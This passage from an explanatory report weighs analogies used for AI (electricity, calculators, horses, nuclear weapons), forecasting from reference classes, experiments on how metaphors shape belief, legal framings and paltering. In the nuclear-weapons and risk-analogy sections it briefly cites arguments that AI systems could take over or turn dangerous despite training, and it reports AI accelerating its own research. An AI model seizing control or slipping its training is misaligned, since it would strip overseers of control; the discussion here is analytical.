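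Both sides seem to be right, but about different tasks. A doctor who wants a second opinion can get one from AI today, but a hospital that wants AI to order tests has to change its records, rules and liability arrangements. The comparison with electricity fits the hospital's case much better than the doctor's.

The comparison with earlier technologies doesn't fit criminal uses of AI. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their case for being calm about misuse therefore relies on a separate argument, that society can strengthen its defences.

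According to a commenter in the forum discussion *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, the test of everyday computer use described earlier, which is high enough to raise the question of whether his condition has been met. But few people would keep an assistant who failed at more than a quarter of such tasks.

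### Print, libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the comparison with electricity. Its four authors, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. In a market, for example, a manufacturer who buys tin doesn't have to know that a mine has flooded, because the higher price is enough to make him use less.

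Such summaries leave things out. Farrell and his co-authors give the example of central banks, which tracked a few key variables before the 2008 financial crisis and paid little attention to the housing market. A language model also summarises more text than anyone could read, and someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

They use the comparison to raise questions about society. They expect AI companies to come into conflict with the people whose work the models learn from, just as publishers who want cheap writing conflict with writers who want to be paid well. They ask whether AI will make culture more uniform, as Max Weber feared bureaucracy would. They also note that print eventually came with editors, peer review and libel laws, which people had to fight for. These are good uses of an analogy. The conflict over print arose because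 one group produced the text and another distributed it, as is also the case with language models.

The same article also makes a claim about capability, that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that more data and computing power won't change this. The comparison can't support that claim. A library catalogue does nothing until someone looks something up in it, but bureaucracies can carry out plans that last for years, and one of them built the atomic bomb. Since both belong to the same category, we can infer very little about what a system can do from the fact that it belongs there too.

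Developers now routinely run language models as agents, including the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still consider it a basic mistake to expect such models to develop into agents with motives of their own. They may be right about motivation, because a system can work for days towards a goal that somebody gave it without having its own goals, but then their claim doesn't limit what the system can achieve. Shalizi (2025) also describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval", a phrase that poorly describes producing a proof that nobody had written before.

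### Calculators

In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison noticed that many people were using ChatGPT as a search engine and believing facts it had made up. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a "calculator for words"*, Willison (2023) advised people to give ChatGPT text to work on, as they would give a calculator numbers. For example, they could paste in an article and ask for a summary, a list of its facts or a better title.

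This was good advice about using a chatbot, and Willison had a sound reason for it. He pointed out that one version of Meta's LLaMA model fitted into a 3.9-gigabyte file, which is too small to store every fact accurately. But the comparison made the results sound safer than they were. He had found both Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard adding invented details to text that should have come entirely from their search results.

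He soon added that the writer Andy Baio had pointed out a flaw in the analogy: a calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but a chatbot's answer varies. This difference matters less than it seems, because the variation comes mostly from choosing tokens at random. Turning that off would make the chatbot's answers repeatable but no more accurate. People trust a calculator because it follows a correct procedure for arithmetic, and no similar procedure guarantees a correct summary.

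Anthony Bucci objected to comparing chatbots to calculators because a calculator has a well-defined set of uses, while a chatbot's uses are open-ended. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator will trust its summaries too much, but also won't think to ask it to find the error in a computer program.

People also compare chatbots to calculators when they argue about schools. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered worries about cheating by saying that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested. Schools could adapt because a pupil with a calculator still had to work out which calculation to do. A chatbot can often do the whole assignment, so schools may have to change much more than they did for calculators.

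### Engines and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people might lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs to tractors. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Tractors, lorries and cars could do almost everything people had kept horses for, and more cheaply.

Engines at first increased the demand for horses. Roots of Progress quotes an 1860 American agricultural census that noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and found that railways tended to add to it. Trains could only carry goods between stations, so more trains meant more work for horses at both ends.

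The effect of an engine on horses therefore depended on whether it did part of their work or nearly all of it. The comparison can't show which AI will do. Epoch's tests of its own work suggest that current models, like the railway, do only part of that kind of job, since someone still had to find and fix the mistakes. In bookkeeping or translation, AI might come closer to doing nearly all of the work, as the tractor did.

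Another lesson, from a 2025 essay by Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, is that engines improved steadily but overtook horses suddenly. Suppose, for example, that a day's ploughing costs eight times as much by engine as by horse, and that the engine's cost halves every ten years. For thirty years the horse is at least as cheap, so farmers have no reason to switch. Ten years later the engine costs half as much as the horse, and most farmers have bought one. A steady rise in what AI can do could likewise have little effect on jobs for years, then suddenly a large one.

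Horses couldn't learn a new trade, buy shares in a tractor company or vote. People can do all of these, so even if AI replaced most human work, they could still decide to share the income AI produces. This difference matters for predicting how people will live, but it doesn't make the work any harder for AI to do.

### Nuclear weapons

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern neural networks, has compared AI to nuclear weapons because everyone would lose if there were a nuclear war or if AI systems took over. Other people use the comparison to argue that governments should stop dangerous AI from spreading, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons.

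Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce and gives governments something physical to control. Even so, control has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best systems within months.

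The second point has held up well. On 3 December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The first point needs a qualification, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are therefore a bottleneck of a kind. But a trained model is a file that people can copy, unlike uranium, so controls on chips may delay rivals without keeping an ability scarce once somebody has released a model that has it.

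The argument about controls only matters if AI is dangerous enough to need them. The comparison with nuclear weapons assumes that it is but, like the comparison with a reactor core, provides no evidence.

### Barnett's objection to risk analogies

Hinton's remark is one of ten analogies that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett collected in 2024. Others compare AI to aliens, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett accepts that an analogy can explain an idea, but he objects that people treat these analogies as arguments, and that the analogies give a false impression that somebody has a detailed and credible model of how future AI will behave.

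Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had mentioned people who raise a baby chimpanzee, which may seem charming but could tear off their faces once grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. People try to raise both animals well, but only the chimpanzee supports the conclusion that AI is dangerous. He thinks the chimpanzee is a fair way to show that good training *could* fail, but not that it probably will.

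Critics replied that it is almost impossible to think about something new without analogies, and that Barnett hadn't avoided them himself. He had written that AI systems would be "born directly into our society" and fill "human-shaped holes", which made one reader think of children. That reader thought it more honest to state an analogy openly, because everyone can then see what it assumes. Another argued that nobody should ask whether AI is in general more like an alien or a pet, since a comparison can only be good or bad for making a particular point.

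Barnett's question about the golden retriever is still useful. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to be gentle with humans, but they haven't bred chimpanzees this way. The question therefore shows that the argument depends on whether training a model is more like breeding an animal or raising a wild one, and researchers can study that by looking at what training does to models.

Barnett's critics are right that analogies are hard to avoid, but this doesn't make them good evidence. Barnett allows one use of them as evidence, in which someone collects all the comparable cases, including those that don't suit the argument, and counts how often something happened.

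### The pace of progress in 2026

At least one comparison with earlier technologies does concern what AI will be able to do. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a trend in technology can stop suddenly. Processor clock speeds rose until the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases were too expensive and mostly pointless. Aeroplanes also stopped getting faster, and the SR-71 Blackbird's speed record of 1976 still stands. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that developers might be able to make language models a hundred times larger, or might "already be done".

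Since then, the models have kept improving. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. In November it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, that five-point gain would have taken about four months, but it came about two months after Astra's release.

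This doesn't refute what Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about scaling, because much of the recent improvement came from training on problems with checkable answers, not just from larger models. But anyone who predicted by analogy with processors or aeroplanes that AI would soon stop improving was wrong. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds partly because doing so no longer improved a computer's overall performance much, whereas AI companies still have strong reasons to want more capable models.

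METR examined whether AI is speeding up its own development, which few earlier technologies did. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was published, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

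Steam engines also helped supply their own fuel, by pumping water out of coal mines, so this kind of feedback isn't entirely new, though it seems much faster in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. A doubling at one company is some evidence of that, but it is far from the runaway progress in "AI 2027".

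The economy had changed much less by the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that American growth was average, that unemployment was below 5 per cent, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. The comparison with electricity predicts this combination of rapid technical progress and modest economic effects. But a farmer with horses would have seen the same combination in the years before engines became cheaper, so these figures can't show which comparison is better.

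### One case in many classes

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. She objects to the choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new one. Any case belongs to many such classes, and they can lead to different forecasts.

The logician John Venn gave an example in the nineteenth century. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Should John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, move there? Both statistics apply to him. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here that would be English people with consumption who have lived in Madeira, but there may have been only a handful of them.

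AI raises the same problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether AI will do at least half of an accountancy firm's bookkeeping within five years. The probabilities below are invented.

| Class for AI | Past cases | What usually happened | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New software | Spreadsheets, payroll programs | Firms installed it within a few years, and it did a fixed set of tasks | 50% |
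| General-purpose technology | Steam, electricity | Large gains came decades later, after firms had reorganised | 10% |
| New kind of worker | Recruits, outside contractors | They started within weeks and took on more as they earned trust | 80% |

Giving the classes equal weight produces a probability of about 47 per cent, while giving 80 per cent of the weight to general-purpose technologies and 10 per cent to each of the others produces 21 per cent. The forecast depends heavily on the weights, and there is no record from which to calculate them.

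Forecasters sometimes call the resulting argument "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. It is better to ask what produced the result in each class. Electricity was slow because factories had to change their layout, so it is a good guide to any bookkeeping that the firm would have to reorganise before AI could do it. New recruits start quickly because they can follow instructions and ask questions, so they are a better guide to the tasks that a bookkeeper could hand over by email. The firm could divide its work this way and forecast each part separately.

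Following Reichenbach's advice would mean using recent language models as the reference class instead. They resemble next year's model far more closely than an electric motor does, and people have measured them carefully. But these measurements cover only a few years and are mostly test scores. They can't show what happens to an industry after thirty years of using AI, because no industry has used it that long.

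### How well past cases predict new ones

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested how well people forecast from analogies in an experiment published in 2007. They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a pay dispute with nurses, and asked them to choose what had happened from a short list of outcomes. Some experts used only their judgement. Others used a method called structured analogies, in which they listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and matched its result to an outcome on the list. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers.

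| Method | Correct forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts who had two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The method partly answers Barnett's complaint, because the experts had to rate their analogies and someone else drew the conclusion. The method helped a good deal, but more than half of its forecasts were still wrong. The 60 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, since experts who can think of several analogies may simply know more about conflicts.

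The result is a reason to list several comparisons before drawing a conclusion about AI from any of them, but it does not justify expecting 46 per cent accuracy. People have lived through many pay disputes and can recognise another one, but nobody has direct experience of a technology that does research on itself. Questions about AI also seldom come with a short list of possible answers.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has had more success with a statistical method called reference class forecasting. At first, planners ignore the details of their own project. They collect similar finished projects, work out how far each went over budget, and place their own project within that range. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

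In 2004 reviewers applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which the planners expected to cost £255 million before any allowance for surprises. The reviewers used earlier rail projects to estimate that the city would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 per cent chance. The city never built the line as planned, so the forecast was never tested. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared several forecasting methods on completed projects, most of them in construction, and found that Flyvbjerg's did best.

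Reference class forecasting works for railways because many have been finished and accountants have recorded what each one cost. Someone could use the method to estimate when a new data centre will open, or how far a hospital will overspend on an AI system for its records. They couldn't use it to predict when AI will do most office work, because there are no finished cases to put in the reference class.

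The research group AI Impacts asked how often technologies improve suddenly. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, and found ten that would clearly have taken more than a century. One was the first atomic bomb, which released so much more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives that the group put the jump at about 7,000 years.

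But the bomb doesn't seem to have been a clear jump in explosive power *per dollar*, so whether a technology improves suddenly depends partly on what people measure. A jump may also have little practical effect at first. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten, was laid in 1858 and failed within weeks.

About a third of the trends contained at least one large jump, but this doesn't mean that AI has a one in three chance of making such a jump. AI Impacts looked for trends in which people already suspected a jump, so the share among all technologies is probably much lower. The survey does show that large jumps happen, which refutes the claim that technology always improves gradually.

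The same measure applies to AI's recent progress. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra equaled about four months of progress at the earlier rate, far less than a century. By this standard, AI was improving quickly in 2026 but not in sudden leaps, at least on Epoch's index. An index that combines many benchmarks could hide a jump in a single ability, such as proving theorems.

Forecasts that extend AI's own trends may do better on technical questions than on social ones. Narayanan and Kapoor call Daniel Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 "eerily accurate", but they say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and he has conceded this. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", is only one forecaster, and people might not have remembered his predictions if the technical ones had been wrong.

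## Whether comparisons change what people believe

People who argue over phrases such as "autocomplete" or "PhD-level" usually assume these phrases affect what listeners believe. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions by giving people the same information with different comparisons, most famously in an experiment about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions contained the same figures, such as a rise from 330 murders a year to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

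Thibodeau and Boroditsky had first asked other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to hunt down the beast, but they wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime followed a similar pattern. In the beast group, 74 per cent of the answers emphasised police and punishment, compared with 56 per cent in the virus group. The rest emphasised social reforms such as better schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent of students picked the metaphor, and most picked the crime figures.

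Changing a single word, from "beast" to "virus", had almost as large an effect (71 against 54 per cent). But the words had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for one of them before reading a report without the metaphor. In another version, the metaphor affected what people chose to investigate further if it opened the report, but not if it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

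In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own, and the metaphor still affected their answers. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers's *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) repeated this task in four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version that simply called crime a problem. The metaphor made no significant difference in any of them. In the two experiments that asked for people's views both before and after reading, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants.

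Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one policy on the list differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one they ran, for a total of 876 people. The percentages below are calculated from the number of people who chose each policy.

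| How researchers classify neighbourhood watch | Beast group choosing enforcement | Virus group choosing enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| As reform | 34% | 30% |

The direction of the effect therefore depends on how researchers classify one policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason to reclassify it, since they had asked people to rate it. But the remaining gap of about four points could easily be due to chance, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also included characteristics such as age, sex and politics. The clearest difference was in the disputed policy, which 32 per cent of the virus group and 20 per cent of the beast group chose.

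Their other new experiment avoided this problem by offering only two policies, more street patrols or better education. Of the people who read about a beast, 61 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent of those who read about a virus. Christmann and Göhring's *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), a small study that used the original open question, also found an effect. However, the effect was no longer significant when the analysis included answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally.

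A metaphor can probably change some people's answers, but by much less than the 18 points of the first experiment. In the two-policy experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the beast and virus groups. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported the opposite, that the metaphor made a bigger difference than party.

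### Human-like wording about AI

Many critics of AI companies object to words that make a program sound like a person. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, for example, Bender and Inie (2026) reject the description of AI as a "helpful assistant" and argue that human-like language can hide the systems' limitations. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers.

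They recruited people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The participants answered questions before and after reading, on five subjects:

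- who is responsible when AI causes harm
- whether people could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

Hou and her co-authors divided the answers into 13 measures and calculated a Bayes factor for each, which compares how well the data fit the wording having an effect with how well they fit it having none. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on one measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. With 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance.

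A separate group of 97 people read articles warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The first result is more convincing because the question about society was the same before and after reading. The questions about testing differed between the two surveys, and every participant got them in the same order, so harder questions in the second survey could have produced some of the change. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two wordings, since both groups answered the same questions.

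The evidence was inconclusive on whether these articles made readers more worried about losing control of AI. Because the articles combined arguments with a comparison of AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Two earlier experiments, both cited by Hou and colleagues, also found little overall effect of wording. A 2024 study by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two co-authors found that human-like descriptions of AI products did not, overall, make people trust them more. In a 2025 study by John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy, calling the AI in a car "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made little overall difference to how people judged it. Bender's objection to human-like language doesn't depend entirely on such results, because a description can be inaccurate even if it changes nobody's mind. But her study gives little support to the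 claim that a few such words make people trust a product.

### Presenting a model as a companion

A more direct message did change people's beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data. In the rest, one video explained how the models produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own.

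All participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't noticeably change beliefs about mental capacities, but they affected other attitudes, including trust in the models' answers. Chen and her co-authors found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

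In the second study, participants also used answers from a language model to look up facts. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. This result is more useful than a change in ratings, because relying less on them is an improvement whatever one thinks about the minds of language models.

### Why the experiments differ

The results of these AI experiments are compatible because the experiments changed and measured different things. The companion video told people that language models might have intentions, and the survey then asked them whether the models do. In Hou's experiment, the versions of the article differed only in their use of words like "think", and readers then answered questions about doctors, teachers and who is responsible when AI causes harm. To affect those answers, the wording would have had to change what readers believed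 about the system, and that belief would then have had to change their opinions on a different subject.

Readers may also not take such words literally. Someone who says a slow computer is "thinking" rarely believes it has a mind. People who read that crime is a beast didn't take it literally either, but the metaphor suggested a particular response to a problem in a city they knew nothing about. Most Americans had already heard a great deal about AI by 2026, so one more article may have had little effect.

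None of these experiments shows what happens when someone hears AI described as a person every day for years. A small effect could also matter if it reached enough people. Suppose 50 per cent of the people who read one version of an article answer yes to a question, and 52 per cent of those who read the other version do. An experiment with 360 people in each group would detect this difference less than one time in ten. But if it held among all of the roughly 260 million American adults, it would change the answers of about five million people. Hou and her co-authors used more sensitive measures than a single yes-or-no question, but acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

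### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people for their own comparisons, whereas the researchers in the experiments chose them. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like". After removing some answers, including those that seemed to come from a chatbot, they had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group similar answers and then combined the groups by hand into 20 types.

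| Type of metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The researchers also scored every metaphor automatically. They measured how human-like it made AI sound by using a language model to compare the probability of a sentence such as "He is a teacher" with that of "It is a teacher". They measured warmth and competence by how close the metaphor was in meaning to words people associate with each quality. Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and the average warmth score by 41 per cent, while the competence score fell by 8 per cent.

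Language models improved a great deal during those months, so the fall in competence scores is surprising. It may reflect the scoring more than people's opinions of what AI can do. For example, the software rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. Such mistakes may average out over thousands of answers, but a friend could still score lower than a computer on competence because people use different words to describe friends. The rise of "teacher" and the fall of "search engine" are easier to interpret because they don't depend on these scores.

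People whose metaphors for AI suggested more warmth or competence also tended to trust it more and to be more willing to use it. Their age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the month they answered explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its scores raised this to 21 per cent. "God" and "brain" were associated with higher trust and "thief" with lower trust, although only 57 people had compared AI to a thief.

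Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish what causes what, though Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* treats this link as evidence that people can use metaphors to manipulate trust. Trust could instead affect the choice of metaphor, since someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a wise friend than a thief. A third factor could also affect both. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may distrust AI and call it a thief for the same reason, and persuading her to say "assistant" would probably not make her trust it more. The survey also asked for the metaphor before it asked about trust, which may have influenced the answers about trust. Cheng and colleagues still advise designers to choose metaphors carefully because of the possible effect on users.

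Researchers have to assign metaphors at random to find out whether the metaphors cause trust, as Chen and her co-authors did with their videos. Random assignment can give a different answer from a survey. For example, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that most experiments on human-like product design found mixed results or no effect on trust, while a study of existing users found that those who saw their voice assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more.

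There is better evidence that warmth itself matters. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied the warmth and competence of human and AI partners in a game that measures trust. The 400 participants trusted the AI partners less than the human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth. But the metaphor someone uses for an AI system is only one of many things that can make it seem warm or cold.

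### Comparisons in law and policy

A comparison can have consequences in court even if it has no effect on ordinary readers. Judges often decide which familiar thing a new technology most resembles, then apply the rules for that thing. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 descriptions of AI and considers what each implies for policy. His list includes "autocomplete on steroids", "blurry JPEG of the web", "the new electricity" and nuclear weapons, as well as terms few people would notice are comparisons, such as "product".

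If lawmakers treat AI as a product, they can apply existing product safety laws. Maas warns that these laws may miss dangers that arise while a company is developing a system, as well as harms to people's rights that don't look like consumer injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* also explains that the American armed forces described "cyberspace" as another domain of conflict, like land, sea, air and space, which in Maas's view helped justify creating the US Cyber Command. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since the armed forces had other reasons to defend computer networks and might have created the command anyway.

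In American law, a company's liability for what its chatbot writes may depend on a comparison. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for content that other people created, but not for content they helped to create. A chatbot's maker will probably be protected if a court decides that the chatbot is like a search engine, but could be liable if the court decides that it creates content. A judge could reach either conclusion without trusting chatbots any more or less.

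The companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney face a similar copyright dispute. The people suing them called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures and produce mash-ups of them. Critics reply that the models don't store such copies, and prefer to compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. That comparison would suggest either that copyright law doesn't cover training or that training is fair use, which is copying the law allows without permission.

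The phrase "collage tool" includes a factual claim, that the model contains copies of the pictures. Experts can investigate whether that is true, even though Maas writes that a metaphor can't really be "wrong", only more or less suitable. A model might have stored only some of the pictures, and then neither comparison would fit all of them. The art inspector comparison leaves out that a computer has to load a copy of each picture to train on it, while a person can measure a painting on a gallery wall without copying it. A court could therefore reject the collage comparison and still have to decide whether the companies were allowed to make those copies.

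## How to tell whether a description is a fair summary

Experts can find out whether an image generator stores copies of its training pictures, and the answer would settle much of the argument over whether to call it a "collage tool". Other descriptions remain in dispute even when everyone agrees on the facts. Few people deny that ChatGPT produces text token by token, but people still argue about whether it is fair to call it autocomplete, because they disagree about what a listener will conclude.

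### Saying less than the listener needs

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how a speaker can convey something his words don't literally mean. He starts by observing that conversation is usually cooperative. Listeners assume that a speaker will give as much information as they need, say only what he has reason to believe, keep to the point and express himself clearly.

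One of his examples is a teacher's letter about a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The teacher has bothered to write, so he isn't refusing to help. He taught the pupil, so he must know more, and he knows the reader wants more. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but doesn't want to put that in writing.

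If someone asks an expert whether a chatbot can review a contract and she says only "it's autocomplete", they may infer that the chatbot can't. They would assume that she knows what the product can do and has picked out the fact that matters. If she knows that the product finds most faulty clauses, her reply is true but misleading.

Grice also imagines a reviewer who avoids the word "sang" and writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. Readers assume the reviewer had a reason for being so roundabout and conclude the singing was awful. Low-level descriptions of AI can have the same effect. If a journalist wrote that a model had "emitted tokens that mathematicians accept as a proof", readers would suspect something was wrong with the proof.

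A speaker can cancel this kind of implication by adding a few words. "It's autocomplete, but it finds most of the faulty clauses" is not a contradiction, so the meaning of "autocomplete" doesn't include being useless with contracts.

Grice's theory is better at explaining an implication afterwards than at predicting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* discusses the sentence "Some athletes smoke", which people often take to mean that not all athletes do. The usual explanation is that the speaker would have said "all" if all athletes smoked. But he could also have said "several", and hardly anyone takes him to be denying that several athletes smoke. So we can't work out exactly what listeners will believe from the words "it's autocomplete", and we have to ask them.

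### True statements that mislead

A true statement can mislead people almost as badly as a lie. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The students knew the land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development, and that the buyer's firm built housing.

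The buyers planned a commercial development. When the students asked about this, some buyers admitted it and others lied. The rest talked about their past work, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial development | Lowest price sellers would accept (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
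| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The differences between the misleading answer and the lie were small enough to be due to chance. When the students learned what the buyers had really planned, they also rated buyers who had given the misleading answer about as dishonest as those who had lied.

People seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. In another experiment, participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. One group chose between telling the truth and lying, and 55 per cent lied. A separate group chose between the truth and a true but misleading remark about how smoothly the car drove, and 71 per cent chose the remark. The researchers had given the remark a 60 per cent chance of producing a sale and the lie an 80 per cent chance, so better odds of a sale can't explain why more people chose the remark.

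Other researchers have accused one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she didn't help collect the data for either of these experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

Unlike the buyers in the land experiment, most people who call a chatbot autocomplete probably don't mean to deceive. But a listener can end up with the same false belief either way, so good intentions don't make a description fair.

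In *Highbrow climate misinformation*, the philosopher Joseph Heath complains about a similar problem in writing about climate change. He cites a Guardian headline claiming that just 100 companies were responsible for 71 per cent of global emissions. The figure covers state-owned producers as well as private ones, and investor-owned companies accounted for less than half of those emissions. A careful reader could learn this from the article, but most people take "companies" to mean private corporations. Heath has heard academics propose nationalising fossil fuel companies to speed up the move to green energy, though he thinks this would probably slow it down.

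Kelsey Piper took "highbrow misinformation" from Heath for her article about language models. Her case is harder to prove than his. Heath can identify the word readers misunderstand and the figure that corrects them, while Piper has to show what readers infer from "predicts the next word" and that the inference is wrong.

She also says it is false that ChatGPT writes by making statistical guesses about the next word, whereas Lin thinks next-token prediction accurately describes the mechanism. Both are partly right, because a post-trained model still predicts tokens but no longer guesses how an existing text continues.

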